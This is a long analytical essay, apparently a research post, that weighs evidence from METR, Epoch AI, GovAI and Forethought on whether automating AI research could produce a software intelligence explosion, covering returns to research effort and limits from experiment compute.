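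According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, not a replacement. METR's estimate is compatible with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, because METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since.

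METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. But its view had changed several times as more detailed information came in, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

The public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and used it heavily. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount "hard to say exactly". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

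### How solid is the doubling?

METR's result applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* METR's warning that "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's results also suggest this, since the one measure that didn't accelerate was the one furthest from what developers train for. This matters for a software intelligence explosion because much research is messy. Models could get twice as good at implementing experiments each year and still be poor at choosing which ones to run.

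The baseline may also be too low. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. If the company's normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would drop from 1.9× to 1.5×. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

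The baseline also complicates comparisons with the industry. It starts in March 2024, just before Epoch AI found that the ECI began rising nearly twice as fast. The two figures can't reliably be multiplied to conclude that progress is now almost four times as fast as in 2023, because Epoch AI's is based on the best model from any company, while the other covers a single company on a different index.

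Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because they don't have scores for the unreleased models. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress continued at the same rate afterward as before.

Staff surveys provide much weaker evidence than the benchmarks. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

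In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its sample size, coarse answers and framing, and cited research showing that people are badly calibrated on these questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of the time. Those tools are long out of date, but the experiment shows why measured times are better evidence than impressions. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4× to 2×, far below 12×.

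The meaning of a figure like 12× is somewhat unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of 4×. By its definition, AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance but have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers 4× very unlikely by that standard. A person can easily be 12 times as fast at the parts of the job AI does well but far less than 12 times as productive overall.

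Records of actual work are slightly better evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is far from certain when AI writes most of it.

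Even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't give the speed-up of the whole company, since experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that a reported 4× gain in staff productivity had sped up overall progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt thought that a true 4× gain would speed up progress by about 1.75×. Extending these estimates to a 12× gain gives a speed-up of about 1.6× using Anthropic's and 2.7× using Greenblatt's. The surveys are therefore consistent with METR's finding, but also with a wide range of other findings.

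Anthropic's public estimates have been lower. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It had become less confident in that estimate because models were starting to get nearly everything right on its most concrete tests. METR read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

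I would put more weight on the direction than on the number.

The index, the interviews and the internal records all indicate a faster pace, but estimates of how much faster range from 1.3× to 3×.

### Did AI speed up the research, or did compute?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas. If Anthropic's researchers suddenly got far more chips for experiments, they would have found improvements faster even without better AI assistants. Karthik Tadepalli, who ran the GovAI simulations, made this objection on 28 November. He argued that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in research and development compute is included.

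The two positions are closer than they seem. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 1.6. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, it multiplies the pace by 1.3.

A rough estimate of how much extra compute would reduce AI's share to half starts with how much software progress has sped up. Suppose that software used to supply 46% of the growth in effective compute, as in the time horizon calculation, and that training compute is still growing at its old rate. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast, software's contribution has to rise from 0.46 to 1.36 times the old total growth rate, which means software progress is about three times as fast as before.

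Extra experiment compute would explain half of a tripling in the speed of software progress, in multiplicative terms, if it made progress 1.7 times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute about one-third. With those weights, and if progress is proportional to the combined input, Anthropic would need about 5.3 times as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied. If compute were the only input, 1.7 times as much would be enough. Tadepalli's conclusion is therefore easy to accept if compute is what limits research, but would require a remarkable increase in chips if labour is.

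Experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, while AECI scores were rising in a straight line, and that growth had presumably been offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Added compute would therefore explain a faster rise in scores only if compute had also started growing faster than before. Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about 10× a year by Todd's figures, could certainly pay for many chips, but the public version of METR's report doesn't include the figures needed to tell whether compute growth sped up.

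It is also hard to separate AI's contribution from compute's, because AI assistants run on chips. If Anthropic gave its agents ten times as much inference compute and they found more improvements, METR could reasonably credit AI, and Tadepalli compute. The distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion because an acceleration that came from buying more chips for agents would not continue if the number of chips were fixed.

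### Acceleration and headroom

Software progress of 3.5× a year is a little over half an OOM a year. If the tripling is real, the new rate is about 1.6 OOMs, or more than 40×, a year. Like any other acceleration, that would fit both World A, the imaginary world with little headroom, and World B, the one with plenty.

The past year does provide a minimum: if software really improved by 1.6 OOMs after October 2025, at least that much improvement was still possible at the time. But some of the gain may have depended on larger training runs or longer reasoning, which a company without new chips could not have had, so the minimum for software alone may be lower.

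METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which is weak evidence for a high ceiling. Before improvements ran out, companies would probably notice ideas that stopped working or gains that kept shrinking. But growing research effort can hide those signs. If software progress has tripled while AI has made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive, ideas are still plentiful. But if AI has made them 12 times as productive, each improvement now takes about four times as much work as before.

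## Does each doubling of research effort still pay for the next?

A steady rate of software progress is less encouraging if it takes more and more researchers to maintain it. Economists therefore divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The result is the returns to research effort, *r*, which has to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. Most published estimates are between 0.8 and 2, but nearly all of them are too uncertain to show whether *r* is above 1, and they come from years when compute was also growing.

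### The growth equation

The estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity in the whole economy:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

METR used a simpler version of this equation for the NanoGPT speedrun. In both, *A* is the efficiency of the software, *R* is the research effort at a given moment, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The term d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which efficiency rises, and the constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which METR set to 1, describes how well research divides among more people. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while a lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work.

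Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side then has to stay constant, so the boost from growing effort must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas:

λ × growth rate of *R* = β × growth rate of *A*

Rearranging this gives the ratio that researchers estimate:

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

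If effort doubles and efficiency quadruples every year, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 2. In steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so both give the same *r*.

So far people have supplied most of *R*. Once AI does all the research and compute is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β (that is, if *r* is above 1), and progress slows down if λ is smaller.

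The assumption that *R* is proportional to *A* holds exactly only for inference efficiency. Most estimates of *r* use training efficiency, which gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency. If a hundredfold gain in training efficiency were worth only ten times as many researchers, *r* would have to exceed 2 rather than 1. If a more capable model is worth more than the extra copies, because no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, a value below 1 could be enough. In a note for METR, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say that the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic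 progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model, and that their estimates of its parameters are very loose.

### The choice of efficiency trend decides the answer

GovAI estimates from headcounts that research effort at the leading companies has been growing by 0.86 log points a year. Log points are the continuous growth rates used in the previous sections, so effort multiplies by about 2.4 each year. For *r* to be above 1, software efficiency has to grow faster than that. The table divides several of the earlier estimates of software progress by 0.86.

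| Estimate of software progress | Yearly gain | Log points | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin*, scale-independent gains only | 1.09× | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Patel and Han, compute held constant | 1.57× | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| *On the Origin*, all gains | 2.23× | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Language model study of 2024 | 3× | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.79 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's judgement, February 2026 | 10× | 2.30 | 2.7 |

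The loop should slow down if the true rate is 2.23× a year and speed up if it is 3×, and the evidence isn't good enough to tell which is right. The two lowest rows come closest to a world without new chips. They may be too pessimistic, since both rely on small models and the first leaves out new inventions that would work well at whatever scale a company was limited to. But the high values of *r* all come from trends in which compute was growing quickly.

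### Published estimates

The best data come from chess. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts those gains into efficiency by treating about 99 points of chess rating as equivalent to doubling the program's computing time. It measures effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the return to research effort at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and treats this as weak evidence against an explosion if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

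In other fields, researchers usually have only an average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues started from a wide range of possible values of *r* and narrowed it using that average and a count of the people publishing in the field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extends this approach to language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort.

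| Field | Source | *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | 1.1 | – |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | 1.6 | – |
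| Logic-problem solvers | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | 3.5 | – |

Only the language model interval lies entirely above 1. Language modeling is the most relevant field, but papers are a particularly poor measure of effort there because much of the important work happens inside companies that don't publish it. The estimates in the table are also less independent than they seem, since Ho worked on both the chess and language model estimates, and the two image recognition figures come from closely related methods.

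The best-known range, 1 to 4, is higher. It is the best guess in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought. They began with Epoch AI's estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm in a broad survey became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Those rates suggest an *r* of around 4. They then raised their estimate because training efficiency misses improvements made after training, which might add up to a factor of two, and entirely new capabilities, which might add perhaps another factor of two.

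Those two adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements, and together they can turn an *r* of 1 into 4. Because all the data came from a period of growing compute, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with constant hardware. This lower range, which people often leave out when they quote the 1 to 4, is the one that applies to a software intelligence explosion, and 1 is in the middle of it on a logarithmic scale.

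### Why efficiency alone may not be enough

Every estimate so far treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in an October 2026 paper for GovAI that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. Software progress raises both efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do. When AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity can replace each other within a task, though not across all of research.

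Rising efficiency isn't enough because the tasks depend on each other. A company with unlimited code makes little progress if nobody can choose the next experiment. The model includes this dependence through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, borrowed from a model of the whole economy because nobody has measured it for AI research. With that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output only about sixfold over what the human staff could achieve alone. If tasks can't make up for each other at all, the limit is twofold.

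Rising capability isn't enough either, because the number of chips is fixed. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 4,000, each new ability its AI gains only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, so the company's research output can't exceed that of 5,000 researchers.

An explosion therefore has two conditions, each with its own version of *r*, and the lower *r* determines whether progress speeds up. The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort. Tadepalli's pooled efficiency rate of about 2.5× a year is 0.92 log points, and dividing it by effort growth of 0.86 gives a return of 1.07. Doubling cumulative effort would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency must at least double to keep up the pace, which corresponds to a return of 1, about 6% lower than this estimate.

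The capability return takes more steps to calculate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers AI's share from METR's time horizon, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At these rates, software shrinks the human-only share of research by about two-thirds every year. Even a small shortage of human work holds back the rest of the research, so reducing that share raises the limit on research output more than proportionally. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

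That figure looks well above 1, but the 60% behind it depends heavily on how the data are fitted. Tadepalli's data included measured human times for 96 tasks, but the crucial part of the distribution was fitted to only the 15 that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, far less than a research project that lasts months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining human work, and the capability return drops to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and the parts of research that lack both may take much longer to automate than their length suggests.

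### What the 49% means

To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values for six inputs and checked which conditions each combination met.

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither met | 7% |

The 49% is the share of combinations that produce a software intelligence explosion when Tadepalli chooses the ranges to cover the published evidence. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, and he says the figure isn't the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of cases.

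Tadepalli then estimated how much of the uncertainty would disappear if each input were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Knowing only the growth of research effort, the most useful of those five, would remove 11%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the combinations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

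The simulations may still understate the uncertainty in that rate. Tadepalli averaged estimates from four sources, and the lowest, which counts only scale-independent gains, is 1.09× a year. But 95% of his simulated values lie between 1.5× and 7.5×, so practically none are as low as 1.09×, and few are as high as Epoch AI's guess of 10×, although that guess is for training rather than inference. The lowest estimate affects the result only by pulling down the average. Without it, and with the other three weighted as before, the efficiency return would be about 1.26. If it were the only estimate, the return would be 0.10.

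Tadepalli acknowledges several other gaps. The model includes compute for running automated researchers but not for experiments, although he considers experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that task, so it leaves out explosions driven by superhuman judgement. The model also assumes that people always do some share of the work. Tadepalli thinks a different model would be needed if AI took over all of it, as some experts expect within a few years.

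### Is headcount a good measure of effort?

The 0.86 comes from total staff at OpenAI and other AI companies since late 2022, so people who sell subscriptions count as much as people who design training runs. According to GovAI, the number of researchers and engineers across the sector has grown by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 4.4.

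It isn't obvious whose research effort to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. A narrow count also misses work borrowed from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique in the Transformer that owes a lot to image recognition research. If academic and neighbouring research matters and has grown more slowly than the companies' staff, counting only company staff makes *r* look too low. However, a company racing ahead on its own during an explosion wouldn't get the same outside help.

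Headcount also leaves out the AI systems that now do some of the research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people giving only broad oversight. By August the figure was 26%. If AI doubled a company's effective research workforce in a year when staff numbers grew at their usual pace, research effort would grow by 1.55 log points. Software would then have to improve 4.7-fold that year for the ratio to reach 1, rather than the 2.4-fold calculated from staff numbers alone.

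Recent progress also causes the opposite error. The simple ratio equals *r* only while software improves at a steady rate. If progress is accelerating, as METR found at Anthropic, then effort is growing faster than ideas are getting harder to find, and the ratio is lower than the true *r*. So an estimate of *r* from 2026 data that used only headcounts would be pushed up by one error and down by the other, and outsiders don't have the data to tell which error is larger.

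The growth rates in the ratio also come from different periods. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, his inference prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and his other efficiency trends mostly go back to 2012. If effort grew by only 1.5× a year in the decade before late 2022, software progress of 3× a year would imply an *r* of 2.7 rather than 1.28.

More fundamentally, any two quantities that grow steadily have a ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Erdil and colleagues tested this with US data on research and productivity from 1948 to 2014. The two series rose so closely together that 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. It would be strange if research had no effect on AI software,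 but the data give no direct way to check whether an analyst has chosen the right measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure improves the fit significantly.

### Did researchers or chips produce the gains?

During the years these estimates cover, researchers had more chips for experiments each year, and larger training runs made some old inventions more valuable. In the simple ratio, both effects count as the researchers' work, which probably makes *r* too high for a world with fixed compute. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which suggests that software research depends on better hardware.

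One response is to count compute as part of research effort. Ho and Whitfill did this with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so combined effort grew by about 1.15 log points a year. Dividing annual software progress of 1.1 log points by that growth gives an *r* of 0.96, compared with 1.29 if staff are the only input.

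The 0.96 figure applies to a company that can increase both researchers and chips. If the number of chips is fixed, the company can only add researchers, so the return is lower still unless they can make up for the experiments it can't run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can do this.

Some errors make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and companies with plenty of chips had little reason to look for methods that use fewer experiments. I still expect *r* on fixed compute to be lower than the historical ratio, because growing compute affected every dataset used to estimate that ratio, while the size of the missing gains is mostly guesswork.

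### How much acceleration would a given *r* produce?

If *r* is only slightly above the threshold of 1, progress accelerates slowly. With *r* at 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would take 96% as long as the one before. If λ is 1, software would have to improve by *r*/(*r* − 1) orders of magnitude before progress became ten times as fast.

| *r* | Improvement needed before progress is 10× as fast |
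|---|---|
| 1.07 | 15 OOMs |
| 1.26 | 4.8 OOMs |
| 1.89 | 2.1 OOMs |
| 4 | 1.3 OOMs |

World A, the imaginary world with little headroom, has two OOMs left, and World B has six. If *r* is 1.07, neither would come close to a tenfold acceleration before reaching its ceiling. If *r* is 1.26, only World B would reach tenfold, although measured *r* would be the same in both worlds until then.

Chan and colleagues worked out a faster scenario by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. In this scenario, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start, and software has improved about 360-fold, or 2.6 OOMs.

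This timing depends on λ and β separately, and the data determine their individual values much less well than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months and five OOMs of improvement.

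The value of *r* also doesn't measure the jump in research effort when AI first takes over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so software could improve quickly for a while even if *r* were below 1.

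With those numbers and a λ of 1, the growth equation implies that progress would become thousands of times faster overnight. This is absurd because experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to wait for others. Economists tested the equation on research workforces that grew by a few percent a year, so it is a poor guide to a workforce that multiplies by thousands.

Finally, holding *r* constant means assuming that progress never ends. Forethought accepts that *r* must fall to zero at the physical limit, where more research can't improve the software, but the historical ratio can't show when the fall begins because it averages over improvements that people have already found. If *r* for language models had dropped from 1.9 to 1.1 in the past few years, both values would lie within Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval, so their data couldn't have shown the change.

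## Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop the process early?

Software progress could stall with several orders of magnitude of improvement still possible, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a company has a million automated researchers but a fixed stock of chips, most of the researchers may end up waiting for chips.

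How much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. The main attempt to measure this at AI companies gives opposite answers, and which one is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

### Can thinking replace testing?

Economists describe the trade-off between research labour and compute with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

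At an elasticity of zero, research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions. Suppose testing an idea requires a training run that uses all of a company's chips for three months. The company then gets four results a year, whether it has ten researchers or ten million. At an infinite elasticity, a set number of hours of thought can always replace a set amount of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment on chips.

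If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually make up for a lack of compute, and the loop accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as in the previous section. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research output, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu point out that in that case a constant staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which they find fairly implausible.

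If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, there is no ceiling on progress, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one-third, so *r* would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models would shrink to an effective 0.63, and progress would slow down.

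### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they collected or estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training.

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using a lot more compute per researcher, and these companies did. In the baseline model, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee, an elasticity that makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

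The alternative model counts experiments instead of computing operations. It defines the number of frontier experiments a company can run as

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

If *x* is 1, every experiment has to be as large as a frontier training run. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of that size, *x* is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

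The same data support both results because operations became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose chips halve in price relative to wages while the largest training runs grow tenfold. An operation then costs half as much, but a frontier experiment costs five times as much. As these prices changed, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If operations are the right measure of compute, companies spent more on it as it became cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. If frontier experiments are the right measure, companies spent more on compute as it became more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

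Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though the model is meant to measure how that number affects research. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

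Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 ratio of experiment compute to training compute at about nine to one rather than one to three, when only the final runs of released models count as training. If the ratio had stayed constant, its size wouldn't affect the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over the decade could change both.

The baseline result also depends heavily on the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

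The same paper reports a more recent sign that labour and compute may be substitutes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that was very short of compute for experiments would be unlikely to give agents so much more of its compute. But the share probably started very small, and the agents may mostly have replaced human programming rather than experiments.

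### How low could the ceiling be?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They would consider a software explosion about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but they think research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around 3× to 4× a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but accept that it can't show how far labour could replace experiments.

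For want of a good estimate for AI, they borrow one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. At that value, they say, an explosion would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency. They don't show the calculation, but it is possible to reconstruct one that fits. The usual formula, with labour and compute given equal weight, is

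pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is compute and *L* is labour, both relative to today, and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. For manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4. With that value, if compute stays at today's level and labour grows without limit, the pace can rise to only about six times today's.

That advantage wears off as ideas get harder to find. If *r* is 1, each improvement takes six times as much research once software is six times as efficient, so progress returns to its original pace after about 0.8 OOMs. Software would keep improving after that, but more slowly than before AI took over the research.

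The table extends this calculation to other elasticities. The last column uses the more generous *r* of 1.89 and gives an upper limit, because it assumes unlimited labour from the start.

| Elasticity | Fastest possible pace, equal weights | Fastest possible pace, compute weighted two-thirds | Improvement before the pace falls back to today's (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× | 0.6 OOMs |
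| 0.67 | 4× | 2.3× | 1.1 OOMs |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× | 1.4 OOMs |
| 0.83 | 32× | 8× | 2.8 OOMs |
| 0.87 | 100× | 15× | 3.8 OOMs |
| 0.91 | 1,000× | 58× | 5.7 OOMs |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | – |

World B, the imaginary world with plenty of headroom, has six orders of magnitude left. At an elasticity of 0.83, the loop would cover less than half of them before progress dropped back to its old pace. Researchers would cover the rest slowly unless they got more chips.

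Small differences in the elasticity therefore matter a great deal, and estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to its value here. Davidson points out that the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of only about two in the settings behind the economic estimates, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms reorganise to make better use of the inputs they have plenty of.

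Factory data also don't measure the effect of smarter workers. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The manufacturing figure would allow at most that same sixfold speedup, even with unlimited labour. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest how restrictive the manufacturing figure is.

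Davidson finds a maximum below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, which puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this on what researchers say they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments, choosing more carefully which ideas to test and stopping unpromising runs early. His calculation gives compute and labour equal weight. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill, an elasticity of 0.83 would give a maximum of only 8×, so his view of the maximum would require an elasticity closer to 1.

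Erdil and Matthew Barnett also argued that better programming tools had already automated much of research without any dramatic acceleration. Their argument has become less convincing since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But a doubling is well below the sixfold limit that the manufacturing figure implies, and Anthropic was adding chips at the time.

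### Can experiments keep getting cheaper?

Davidson's more fundamental reply is that research needs compute to run experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. They can also run twice as many automated researchers. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and the loop again accelerates if *r* is above 1.

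Sceptics answer that better software also improves frontier models. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it could run 1,000 experiments on models as capable as the old test models. But its largest run would now produce a much better model, and it could still run only 100 experiments at 1% of that scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion isn't possible. They think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

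Davidson thinks researchers could learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. He adds that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. By his account, this has sharply reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, yet software progress hasn't slowed. If he is right, Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant number of near-frontier experiments is false. But the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence that experiments don't matter, because research staff grew quickly over the same years and the estimates of software progress are too rough to rule one out.

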